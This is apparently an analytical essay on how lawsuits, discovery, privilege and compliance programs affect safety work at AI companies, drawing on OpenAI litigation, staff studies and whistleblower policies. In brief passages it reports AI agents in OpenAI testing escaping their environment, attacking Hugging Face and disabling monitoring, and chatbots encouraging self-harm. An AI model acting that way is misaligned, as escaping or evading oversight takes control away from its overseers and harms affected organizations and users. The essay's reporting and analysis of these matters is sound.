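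Murati is a strong witness because she spoke under oath about conversations she took part in. She now runs a rival company, but in 2023 she wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors to justify removing him, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). McCauley's account is weaker corroboration than it seems, because she may have heard the story from Murati. The two versions could also differ because Altman misunderstood his lawyers, though Murati evidently did not think so.

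OpenAI is not known to have answered this claim. Altman's lawyers filed a brief complaining that Musk's lawyer had paraded unsubstantiated accusations against Altman, Tech Brew reported. The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misreported the legal advice, because the case was about OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a for-profit company.

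McCauley also testified that the board was not confident it had enough information to make good decisions, Courthouse News reported. Without that information, directors can't make much use of their power to overrule a release.

Plaintiffs can quickly reuse testimony from other lawsuits. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman within weeks of the verdict and used evidence from the Musk trial in its complaint, according to LBC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over AI safety*. Florida alleges that OpenAI tested GPT-4o for one week instead of several months and that Altman personally overruled staff who asked for more time. OpenAI had told the Washington Post in 2024 that it did not cut corners on safety, though it admitted the launch was stressful. The Florida Attorney General claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and makes all other allegations "upon information and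 belief".

### Whether OpenAI's safety statements misled the public

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. They allege that OpenAI put profit first and misled people into thinking ChatGPT had gone through adequate safety testing, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. They also allege that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and encouraged self-harm. Mint (2026) reports that the states want civil penalties and orders to stop misleading claims, and that some want OpenAI to delete data it allegedly collected unlawfully from minors.

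OpenAI responded that its protections for young people were among the best in the industry, that no system was perfect, and that it would work with the states on rules for every AI company. It had also introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. All the incidents in the complaints may have happened before then, but Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the teen version's protections did not work as intended.

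The eight lawsuits probably don't rest on eight separate investigations. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud* quotes Arizona's accusation that OpenAI misled the public into believing that it "is a responsible actor". Idaho's complaint uses nearly the same sentence, according to Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*. Shared drafting is normal when states coordinate, but it makes the number of lawsuits a poor measure of the strength of the evidence.

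The states will have trouble with the vaguer statements. American courts generally treat broad boasts as "puffery" that no sensible customer would rely on, and a company's claim to be responsible may well count. A statement that a company ran a particular test is easier to disprove. Florida's complaint opens with OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT was "built with safety in mind", which could be true of a product that is still unsafe.

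California's lawsuit concerns more specific statements about how OpenAI develops and tests its models. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI had assured the public it ran such tests under strict controls and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Monitoring logs and staff messages could show whether oversight was constant.

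The complaint also cites OpenAI's admission to the attorney general that it lost control of agents more than 80 times. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these were self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI said the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. It had published a technical report and an independent report, notified the organizations affected and strengthened its safeguards.

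The state also accuses OpenAI of obstruction. According to the complaint, the company responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. Myrow (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the attorney general's office several times. No court has ruled on the claims by California or the eight states.

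California is asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control, each defendant would pay up to $200,000, about four minutes of revenue for a company earning $25 billion a year. Courts can also count misleading messages. In 2022 a California appeals court left Johnson & Johnson owing about $302 million for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each communication. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and wants a judge to order changes to its practices, which could affect the company far more than the penalties.

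### How lawsuits can pay for safeguards

A safety team that asks for money competes with teams that promise revenue. A lawsuit gives the safety team a figure for potential losses to weigh against that revenue, and a settlement can require safety spending directly. Meta agreed in August 2026 to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. It then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures, presumably because it did not want to be the only company bearing the cost. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s, after several families sued it over harm to their children.

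Pressure can also work before a state sues. In September 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and his Delaware counterpart raised children's safety with senior members of OpenAI's legal team, who were already negotiating with them over the company's restructuring. Bonta told The San Francisco Standard, "We leave it to them for the how" (*California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety*, 2025). Later that month he said he was "encouraged" by OpenAI's changes (Insurance Journal, *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms*, 2025). When officials demand results but leave the methods open, a company's safety staff can choose measures that might help.

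Companies sometimes worry that fixing a product will look like an admission that it was dangerous. American evidence rules reduce that worry, even when privilege doesn't apply. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally prevents a plaintiff from using a safeguard added after an injury to prove that the company had been negligent. California has a similar rule. Neither rule covers warnings that staff wrote before the injury, so a company has less legal protection for those warnings than for the fix.

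### How lawsuits force companies to keep records

A company that expects a lawsuit must normally stop deleting relevant records. After the Hugging Face break-in, 15 state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the incident. A coalition of 42 states had already subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for documents on company policies, minors and flattery by its models, according to *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026).

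Judges can punish companies that fail to preserve evidence. Google employees could discuss sensitive subjects in chats that were deleted after 24 hours unless someone changed the setting. In an antitrust case in 2023, Judge James Donato found that Google had failed to preserve chats it should have kept, and he let the jury assume that the missing ones would have hurt the company. In another antitrust case in 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema criticized Google for losing chats and for its "misuse of the attorney-client privilege", because it had encouraged employees to add lawyers to sensitive messages. She wrote that the conduct might well deserve sanctions, but she did not need to impose any to decide the case.

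Keeping everything can also be unfair to people outside the dispute. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including chats that users had deleted, for the copyright case brought by the New York Times and others. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises to users, and a user who had deleted a conversation about an illness had good reason to agree. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

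Companies can also use discovery against their critics. During the Musk lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and the Midas Project, two groups that had criticized its restructuring. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said the company had demanded his communications about SB 53, which he called intimidation. Kwon replied that OpenAI was looking for undisclosed ties to Musk and that sending a sheriff's deputy with a subpoena was standard practice. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and said he might be risking his career by doing so. He was questioning whether a lawful tactic was right. Although lawsuits can harm people, as products can, companies rarely describe an ethics review of their own litigation.

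### Why companies may avoid studying harm

Research that finds a danger can help a company fix it, but plaintiffs can also use it to prove to a jury that the company knew about the danger. In 2020 Meta ran a study called Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression and anxiety. Meta ended the work. According to filings that became public in November 2025, one employee worried that keeping the results quiet would look like tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. Meta said it had stopped the study because the method was flawed.

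In October 2025, Yvonne Williams, a judge in Washington, D.C., found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings about harm to teenagers in order to reduce the company's liability. She ruled that the city could see these communications under the crime-fraud exception, which removes attorney-client privilege from advice that furthers a crime or fraud. Meta called the discussions routine and appropriate and said nobody had deleted any findings. The case is about social media, but Meta's chatbots raise many of the same questions about teenagers.

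Some companies have asked courts to protect candid safety research with a "self-critical analysis" privilege. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the federal appeals court that covers California refused to apply one to routine safety reviews. The judges reasoned that companies would carry out such reviews anyway, because preventing accidents is the best way to avoid lawsuits. This reasoning is less persuasive for a chatbot that makes some users slightly more depressed than for a ship with a slippery deck. An injured passenger knows what happened, but without the company's research nobody may ever connect the users' depression to the chatbot.

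A company that refuses to investigate a risk can still lose a negligence case over harm it should have foreseen. But punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, usually require something worse than carelessness, such as consciously ignoring a danger, so they are harder to win against a company that never studied the risk.

### Moving the discussion to lawyers

If ordinary safety notes can reach a jury, staff have a reason to hold the discussion with a lawyer and label it privileged. Employees may then speak more frankly, and the lawyer may tell executives something they would have dismissed from a researcher. But sharing privileged advice widely can endanger the privilege, so the company has to restrict who sees it. This may exclude the outside auditor and the clinician or engineer who could have spotted a mistake.

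Courts limit how far companies can use lawyers to keep ethics reviews privileged. In *In re Grand Jury* (2021), a federal appeals court held that when a message has both a legal and a business purpose, the primary purpose decides whether it is privileged. A review focused on whether a feature is good for lonely teenagers would probably not be privileged, even if the general counsel chaired the meeting, while one focused on how a negligence claim would turn out probably would be. Lawyers therefore have a reason to frame the meeting as a discussion of liability, and the participants may then spend less time on whether the feature is right.

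In the copyright litigation in New York, OpenAI claimed that internal chat messages in which its staff discussed deleting data from LibGen were privileged. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang found that most of the messages were not, because nobody in them had asked for legal advice and no lawyer had commented. OpenAI disagreed and said it would appeal.

An investigation after an incident may not be protected from disclosure either. After a huge data breach at the bank Capital One in 2019, its lawyers commissioned a technical report from a security firm. The bank argued that the report was protected because it was prepared for litigation, a protection separate from attorney-client privilege. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand the report over, because the firm would have written much the same report even if a lawsuit had been unlikely. An AI company that investigates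 an escaped agent could face the same problem, since it needs to know what happened whether or not it expects a lawsuit.

### Publishing less

California used OpenAI's own disclosures against it. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint cites the company's October report that agents inside OpenAI had been able to disable monitoring, and research from a month later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers needed to know about both findings, but a lawyer at another company could easily conclude that it should keep such findings private, particularly if it had already told customers that its monitoring was good.

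In September, OpenAI had published a framework for disclosing incidents that favored transparency "even when significance is uncertain", Reuters reported. OpenAI's future reports will show whether the lawsuit makes it more cautious about disclosure. A court could encourage disclosure by distinguishing a company that reports a failure promptly from one that advertises safety it knows it lacks.

Privilege rulings can also make companies say less. In the New York copyright case, OpenAI first said it deleted its LibGen data because the data was not in use, and later claimed that its reasons were privileged. Wang held that the company could not give a reason and then hide communications that might contradict it. The rule is fair to the authors who sued, but a cautious lawyer may then advise the company to give no reasons at all, and outsiders need those reasons most to judge a decision. In the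 case against Meta over pirated books, Chhabria refused one of the company's requests for secrecy and wrote that it was designed to avoid bad publicity, not to protect business secrets.

### An invented example of the calculation

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users and each has a one-in-a-million chance of suffering serious harm from it in a year. The company should expect 10 cases of serious harm that year. If each is valued at $5 million, the total is $50 million. These figures are invented.

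If a chatbot contributes to 10 harms totaling $50 million, most victims will recover nothing, because some won't realize that the chatbot contributed, others won't sue, and some will lose. If the company pays for only 10% of the harm, its expected liability is $5 million. A $20 million safeguard that prevents all 10 harms would leave society $30 million better off, but a company that counts only liability would see it as a $15 million loss.

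| What changes | Expected cost without the safeguard | Is the $20 million safeguard worthwhile for the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $5 million | No |
| Juries add punitive damages of four times the compensation | $5 million + $20 million = $25 million | Yes |
| 100,000 customers paying $240 a year leave for a year | $5 million + $24 million = $29 million | Yes |
| Victims recover 50% of the harm instead of 10% | $25 million | Yes |

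The safeguard breaks even only if punitive damages reach three times the compensation. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argued in *Punitive Damages* that a defendant who pays for only a fraction of the harm should pay more in each case to make up for the rest. Here the company pays for one dollar of harm in ten, so punitive damages would have to be nine times the compensation to bring its total liability to $50 million. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional, so nine times is about the limit. Juries also award punitive damages in only some of the cases that plaintiffs win, so the real effect is smaller.

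Reputation can matter more than the courts. The company would break even if 62,500 customers, or 0.6% of its users, left for a year. But customers leave only if they hear about the harm, so secrecy weakens this incentive too.

If the company faced no punitive damages and lost no customers, victims would have to recover 40% of the harm for the safeguard to pay for itself. New rulings can improve their chances of recovering damages. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother whose son had killed himself to pursue a claim that Character.AI's app was a defective product. Claims about a product's design can be easier to win than claims about carelessness, because the plaintiff may not have to prove what the company's staff were thinking.

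Suppose nobody has studied the harm, and a good internal study would help victims recover 50% of their losses instead of 10%. If the company runs the study, it can expect $25 million in liability without the safeguard, so the $20 million safeguard becomes the cheaper choice. If it doesn't run the study, it expects to pay only $5 million. A company guided by liability alone would therefore skip the study, and the 10 people would still be harmed. An ethics reviewer would start from the $50 million in harm and recommend both the study and the safeguard.

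Writing down the calculation is risky as well. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a Ford Pinto that burst into flames after a collision. It found evidence that Ford's managers had known of cheap ways to make the fuel tank safer and had weighed the cost of these changes against the deaths and injuries they would prevent. The jury had awarded $125 million, which the trial judge reduced.

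## What staff report in interviews, surveys and experiments

Court filings and leaks mostly show what staff wrote about decisions that later went badly. Researchers who interview staff learn more about routine work, such as filling in a risk assessment shortly before a launch that leads to no lawsuit.

Deng and colleagues' August 2026 review of 161 studies is the largest collection of this research. It covers peer-reviewed work published up to August 2025. Most of the studies used interviews, but 28 used surveys, with about 200 respondents on average, and 26 used workshops. Because few of the studies were experiments, the review is a good source on what staff think of their work but offers little evidence about whether a particular procedure changes what a company does.

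### More formal jobs, but low priority

In the older studies, ethics work often depended on chance, such as a developer noticing a bias by accident or colleagues starting to talk about one at the water cooler. From 2023 onward, researchers found more steering committees, mandatory checklists and internal audits, and some staff now had performance targets for the quality of their documentation. Comparisons between old and new studies are risky, because the researchers usually spoke to different people. Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners reported that AI ethics had become more important.

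Budgets and schedules have improved much less. More than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies often give responsible AI work lower priority than building and releasing AI systems. Staff had to fit their tests into product teams' schedules, which sometimes left time for only a superficial bias check. Many took on work outside their own jobs because their teams were too small, and some burned out. The problem was worse at startups.

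Almost any department will tell an interviewer that it needs more people, so such complaints prove little by themselves. The accounts of rushed tests are more convincing because they describe specific work that staff had to skip, and similar accounts appear in studies from 2019 to 2025.

Most of the review's authors work at Microsoft, but this doesn't seem to have softened their main finding, which is unflattering to the industry. The connection may matter more for their advice to governments, since they recommend rules that are easy for companies to implement, and Microsoft would have to follow them. All nine authors had also published studies that met the review's criteria, so they were partly assessing their own work. They give inconsistent figures for the share of studies with American participants, about 80% in one passage and 38% in another.

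Few participants were from Asia, so the review offers little evidence about Chinese developers. It also offers little about the companies that build the most capable models. Deng and colleagues say researchers still need to study OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and most of the 161 studies concern older predictive systems, not chatbots or agents. Researchers have also paid much less attention to lawyers, compliance officers and executives than to engineers, designers and responsible AI specialists, although executives made the final decision in many of the cases that lawsuits have revealed.

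### The people who "owned" ethics in 2019

In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd studied "ethics owners", their term for people whose employers had made them responsible for ethics. They interviewed 17 people at well-known companies with more than 1,000 employees and headquarters or large offices in California, and drew on their own fieldwork, including meetings of ethics owners. They did not name the companies, so readers can't tell how many were leading AI developers. The study also predates ChatGPT and the first safety frameworks.

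One ethics owner had turned the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guide for screening out problematic customers. Many others were still working out where their job belonged, since it overlapped with legal, policy, research and product design. At nearly every meeting the researchers attended, ethics owners discussed how to include some measure of ethics in annual performance reviews. Those reviews rewarded revenue, launches and clicks, so an engineer who delayed a product over an ethical concern could expect a worse review.

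Several participants said that technology companies often grow very large before they create such jobs, and that by then the discussion is mostly about avoiding losses. One said that ethics never earns a company money but "can save you a lot of money". Another defined ethics as "doing the right thing when the wrong thing is possible or easy and legal". This participant said that as a company matures, responsibility moves from engineering managers who care about the ethics to boards, senior executives and general counsels, who in some countries are liable for violations.

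That definition fits ethics review well, but the arrangement he described doesn't. A general counsel is trained to find out whether something is legal. An action that is legal but wrong can go ahead unless someone else has the job of objecting and enough authority to be heard.

Ethics staff often lacked that authority. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) calls them "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had little organizational support and had to negotiate with coworkers to change anything. The study also suggests that AI ethics is a good candidate for "means-ends decoupling", in which a company carries out its policy but doing so has little connection to the policy's goal. For example, a company could complete a fairness checklist for every product without making any product fairer.

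### How staff use the law

In many of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, staff who lacked authority appealed to the law, telling their leaders that the company needed responsible AI work to operate in a regulated market. This argument worked especially well at companies with established legal and compliance departments. It could also work before a law took effect, because companies that expected regulation wrote policies, created jobs and set aside money in advance.

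Staff also appealed to reputation and long-term profit, with mixed results. Some companies adopted fairness tools mainly for publicity, and others followed ethical practices only when these suited the business. Customer requests were more useful. For example, work on explaining a model's decisions gained support once customers asked for it.

The law also seems to influence which harms staff worry about. Four surveys compared how practitioners ranked responsible AI concerns, and privacy came first in all of them. Fairness and transparency ranked high in some and low in others. Privacy was also the subject of the best-known laws, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A harm with its own law will probably get a budget sooner than an equally serious harm without one, so emotional dependence on a chatbot, which few laws mention, would be at a disadvantage.

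In finance, hiring and healthcare, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied, companies often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it.

Using legal risk to justify ethics work may also change the work. A manager who won a budget by promising to reduce the company's legal risk will have to show results, and completed forms are much easier to count than prevented harms. Staff in several studies feared that their reviews were becoming box-ticking, though they mainly blamed a lack of time and people.

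### Watching people tick the boxes

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this happening at a technology organization that wanted all its staff to adopt responsible AI procedures. The researchers spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions in 2023, and interviewed two members of the governance team and three data scientists. They did not name the organization, and nothing in their description suggests it was a leading AI developer.

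The governance team had provided templates, training and personal coaching. Even so, in the project meetings it was invited to, responsible AI came up only once, in passing. One data scientist skipped the template's sections on fairness and validation and filled in only the part about data sources, which she needed for her own task. Another team completed its assessment afterwards to demonstrate compliance to clients. When asked by the researchers about possible concerns with a project, one data scientist immediately said there were none.

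The researchers studied a single organization, could not record the meetings and did not see informal conversations, where staff may have been more thoughtful. Observation is still valuable because people rarely tell interviewers that they fill in safety forms without thinking.

*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes an attempt to prevent box-ticking at a startup that makes AI tools for industrial workers. Eight members of its development team spent 90 minutes in November 2025 discussing 14 requirements from the EU's AI Act. The company's products did not count as high-risk under the act, so it was preparing for requirements that might never apply to it.

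The team welcomed the requirement to log what the system does, because customers had been reporting errors with incomplete descriptions and a log would let engineers trace what had happened. The company already met some other requirements, such as telling users that they are dealing with AI. By contrast, the team rated technical documentation and a formal risk management process as a lot of work for little benefit, and the developers thought these mainly served auditors. One participant wrote afterwards that governance now seemed "less like a necessary evil", but seven of the eight still agreed that it competed with product quality for time and resources.

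Jarvers was the company's AI governance officer as well as a researcher, so colleagues may have been polite about the workshop. Their low opinion of the documentation is more believable, because a governance officer would not want to hear it.

The developers' ratings are a poor guide to what the law should require. Documents for auditors matter most when a company's own staff have missed or hidden a problem, so staff see little benefit in preparing them. A regulator could reduce developers' resentment by explaining what auditors do with each document, but dropping a requirement only because developers find it tedious would be a mistake.

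### When harm to others becomes a risk to the company

For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who develop, study or govern AI tools used against human trafficking. The participants came from law enforcement, charities, research and business rather than leading AI developers. Most had a strong moral reason for doing the job, which makes them a useful comparison with ordinary technology workers.

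In commercial work, harm to workers mattered most when it became a legal, financial or reputational risk to a company. One participant, who worked on software that rates supply chains, said that most companies don't care about forced labor and that large public ones respond to investor pressure. Another pointed out that reducing a company's risk may not reduce the risk to workers. Suppose a clothing company learns that a supplier may be using forced labor and cancels the contract. This reduces the company's legal exposure, but the workers may still be trapped in the same factory, making clothes for another company.

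Some teams did put the people affected first. The developers of a tool that screens workers for signs of exploitation considered collecting photographs to tell apart people with similar names. Frontline staff supported the idea, but the team decided that photographs were too dangerous for the workers. The makers of a support chatbot assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder, so they left out accounts and added a quick-exit button.

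Strong moral commitment did not always make people more careful. One investigator cared about privacy law only as far as it required protecting the data they already held. This person said that because exploitation violates human rights, they would use any data they saw fit, whatever the repercussions. A technology developer said ethics was the responsibility of whoever applied the technology. Do-Ngoc and Carmel relied on what participants told them and did not observe their work, so the examples are better evidence of how participants justify decisions than of what their tools do.

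### Edelman's theory of symbolic compliance

In *Working Law*, the sociologist Lauren Edelman (2016) set out a theory of how companies can satisfy a law without achieving its purpose, using American civil rights law as her main case. The law banned discrimination at work but was vague about what employers had to do. Personnel managers and lawyers interpreted it for their companies, which created anti-harassment policies and grievance procedures that other employers copied. Managers then ran these procedures in ways that suited the business. When employees sued, employers pointed to the procedures, and judges increasingly accepted them as evidence that there had been no discrimination. The companies that the law was meant to control had thus helped decide what it meant, which Edelman called "legal endogeneity".

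She and her colleagues tested the theory in *When Organizations Rule*, using a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges became more likely over time to infer fair treatment from the mere presence of such procedures. This was most common when the plaintiffs had little power and when a judge had to rule on something inside the organization that nobody could observe directly. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* adds that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on the procedures without examining them.

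This is good evidence that judges deferred to employers, but weaker evidence that the deference decided cases. A judge who already thinks an employer has the better case may mention its grievance procedure as one more reason to rule in its favor. Court opinions also omit the many disputes that settle.

An AI company could benefit in the same way. Suppose a law requires "appropriate" risk assessment, and a company has a review board that meets every month but has never changed a product. A user who is harmed sues for negligence. The court can't observe how much care the company took, but it can read two years of minutes. If the judge treats the minutes as proof of care, other companies will learn that they need a board and minutes, whether or not the board has any power.

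The staff studies support the first half of Edelman's theory fairly well. The team that filled in its assessment afterwards for clients was documenting a review that had not shaped its work. The startup held an international certificate for managing AI responsibly, but its governance officer found that certification did not automatically make developers aware of what the AI Act required of their products. Deng and colleagues cite Edelman and warn that something similar may already be happening with responsible AI.

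Some evidence also counts against a purely cynical reading. The law required the startup's log, but engineers also wanted it for their own reasons. Some newer studies describe specialists who have established methods for testing fairness and developers who routinely run the tests. Someone hired for appearances may also take the job seriously. Metcalf and colleagues remarked that it was unusual for a profit-seeking company to pay an ethics owner who spent much of her time criticizing the industry.

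None of these studies can test the second half of the theory, because they cover staff, not judges. State attorneys general have so far been suspicious of OpenAI's procedures, but they are its opponents in court. Illinois requires auditors to assess whether senior safety staff have real authority, which is a useful precaution. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's book, asks when symbolic structures might become effective. The startup case suggests that this is more likely when the people who must follow a procedure can see whom it helps.

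### Compliance programs and integrity programs

The business ethicist Lynn Paine drew a related distinction between compliance and integrity programs in *Managing for Organizational Integrity* (1994). A compliance program aims mainly to prevent lawbreaking, usually through rules, monitoring and penalties that lawyers design. An integrity program also takes the law seriously, but it makes managers responsible for ethical behavior and builds the company's values into daily work. Paine argued that an integrity program can prevent damaging ethical lapses and that employees may come to see ethics as part of how the company works rather than a burden.

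American law has given companies a strong reason to have a program to prevent and detect violations. According to *The Organization of Ethics and the Ethics of Organizations* (1993), then-new federal sentencing guidelines made much larger penalties possible for convicted organizations, but allowed a substantial reduction for those with an effective program. This encourages companies to create programs they can describe to a judge, and rules and training records are easier to describe than values.

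*Modeling the Message*, an article in a legal ethics journal, argues that programs based on orders, or "command and control", can also undermine their own goals through their implicit messages. For example, employees who are told only what could get them fired may conclude that everything else is acceptable. That would be dangerous at an AI company, because many harmful uses of AI are still legal.

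*The Separation of Law and Justice* (Scully and Meyerson, 1993) compared two companies, one with a narrower definition of ethics than the other. The narrow definition made people skeptical of the company's commitment, but the company found it easier to manage their expectations. The company with the broader definition seemed truer to the spirit of ethics but was more vulnerable to claims that it had broken its own standards. AI developers now face a more serious version of this problem because California can fine them for departing from their published frameworks. A lawyer may therefore prefer a narrow program even if the staff believe in a broad one.

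The newer studies partly support Paine. Developers at the startup took requirements more seriously when they helped users or improved the product, and the team that rejected photographs acted on its values without any apparent legal order. But at the organization that Nahar and colleagues observed, the governance team tried persuasion, coaching people and explaining the purpose of each step, and most of the data scientists were still indifferent. One developer said she would use the assessment templates only if the organization made them mandatory.

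Values can also mislead people, as they arguably misled the investigator who dismissed privacy. An integrity program gives more influence to what managers and staff already believe is right, so it needs a way to include people who disagree or who would be harmed. Paine's approach sensibly keeps the law as a minimum. The studies suggest that legal pressure can get an assessment started and funded, but that the quality of the thinking depends more on whether staff believe the assessment matters.

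### Experiments on codes and reviews

Interviews can't show whether a code of ethics or a review step changes a decision, because nobody knows what the same person would have done without it. An experiment can compare similar people who work with and without the code.

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, affects how people respond to ethical dilemmas. They gave 11 written dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Telling participants to consider the code had no observable effect on their answers. The participants faced no real consequences, so the result doesn't rule out that a code matters when an employer enforces it. But it gives companies reason to doubt that publishing a list of principles will change behavior.

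Nahar and colleagues tested a way to make a review step more effective. They recruited people who work with machine learning, deliberately including many with little interest in responsible AI, and analyzed results from 29. Each participant chose one of their own projects and completed two parts of Microsoft's impact assessment template, which asks how a system could treat groups of people unfairly. Participants completed the first part without seeing examples. For the second, the researchers randomly gave them either generic stories about possible harm or "sticky" stories, which were vivid, surprising and specific to the participant's project.

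An AI system wrote both kinds of story. In one sticky story, a company uses AI to schedule elevator repairs. The system learns that only one employee uses the accessible elevator, so it keeps postponing the repairs, and he ends up trapped for hours.

| Average per participant | Generic stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first part, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the second part, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
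| Harms listed in the first part | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in the second part | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in the second part | 0.31 | 1.38 |

People who read the sticky stories spent twice as long on the second part as those who read generic stories, and found more than four times as many new categories of harm. One participant, who worked on code generation, said at the start that he didn't really believe in responsible AI. He spent two minutes on the first part and listed no harms. After reading the stories, he recognized that his system might work worse on code written by people who don't use English.

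Seven participants worked for employers that already required harm assessments. The three who read generic stories listed only superficial harms and routine fixes, while the four who read sticky stories thought more about their own responsibility. These groups are far too small to prove anything, but the results fit what the researchers had seen at the technology organization, where requiring an assessment didn't make people think hard about it.

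Everyone in the experiment completed the part without stories first, so practice may explain some of the improvement over that part, but not the difference between the two groups. Participants had to think aloud in front of a researcher, which probably made them more careful than they would be alone. They may also have taken extra time because they were confused. A vivid story may draw attention to a dramatic but unlikely harm and away from a common one, such as a chatbot that gives slightly worse answers to millions of people.

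Most importantly, the researchers measured how much thought people put into a form, not whether they made safer products. They emailed 25 participants two months later, and nine replied. All six respondents from the sticky group reported changes, such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection or checking training data more carefully. None of the three from the generic group reported a concrete change to a project. People who had changed something were probably more likely to reply, and nobody checked what they reported. One participant's team had rewritten its terms and conditions to describe its safeguards, which may have protected the company legally more than it helped users.

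A company that reviews as many products as Microsoft does could run a much better test by randomly assigning some product teams an extra review step. Outside experts who didn't know which teams had received it would then compare the finished products. This would show whether the step had prevented any harm, though the company's lawyers might object to the record it created.

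## Employee reporting, audits and outside scores

When an AI company breaks one of its own safety rules, its employees are usually the first to know. Outside auditors see only what the company lets them examine, and researchers who grade companies rely mostly on public documents. Exposing violations therefore depends heavily on whether employees can report them safely.

### The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements

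In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize the company. Anyone who broke the agreement could allegedly lose their vested equity, the company stake they had already earned. TechRepublic noted that this equity could be worth far more than their salary. Sam Altman said he was "embarrassed" by the provision and promised to change it.

On June 4, current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published the open letter "Right to Warn". They asked companies not to enforce agreements that prohibit criticism, not to retaliate, and to let employees discuss risks openly as long as they protected trade secrets. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company, regulators or independent organizations. All the current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, which suggests they feared the consequences.

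The next month, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they alleged that OpenAI's agreements could have penalized staff for raising concerns with federal regulators and had required them to waive their right to whistleblower rewards. OpenAI told the Washington Post that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

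OpenAI published its internal reporting policy that October. It was the first leading AI developer to do so, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies. AIWI found that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies by January 2026.

### Reporting a breach at Anthropic

Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy, by name or anonymously, to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) or to at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms, document its findings and protect the employee from retaliation.

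Anthropic's board gets a quarterly update that includes reports the investigators rejected, so a director might notice that five people had complained about the same test even if the company dismissed each complaint. If the company confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may also tell the public.

A report about the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) must go to at least one board member. Otherwise the RSO could handle a complaint about their own conduct. The Responsible Scaling Policy has no equivalent rule for the chief executive.

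The procedure covers only breaches of this policy. AIWI pointed out that Anthropic handled other misconduct under policies it had not published. Like Microsoft's Trusted Technology Review, the procedure suits an employee who has seen a broken rule better than one who thinks the rule is wrong. This limit has mattered more since Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, which left fewer specific commitments that could be breached. An employee who finds the company's argument for a release unconvincing disagrees with the executives' judgment but has no breach to report.

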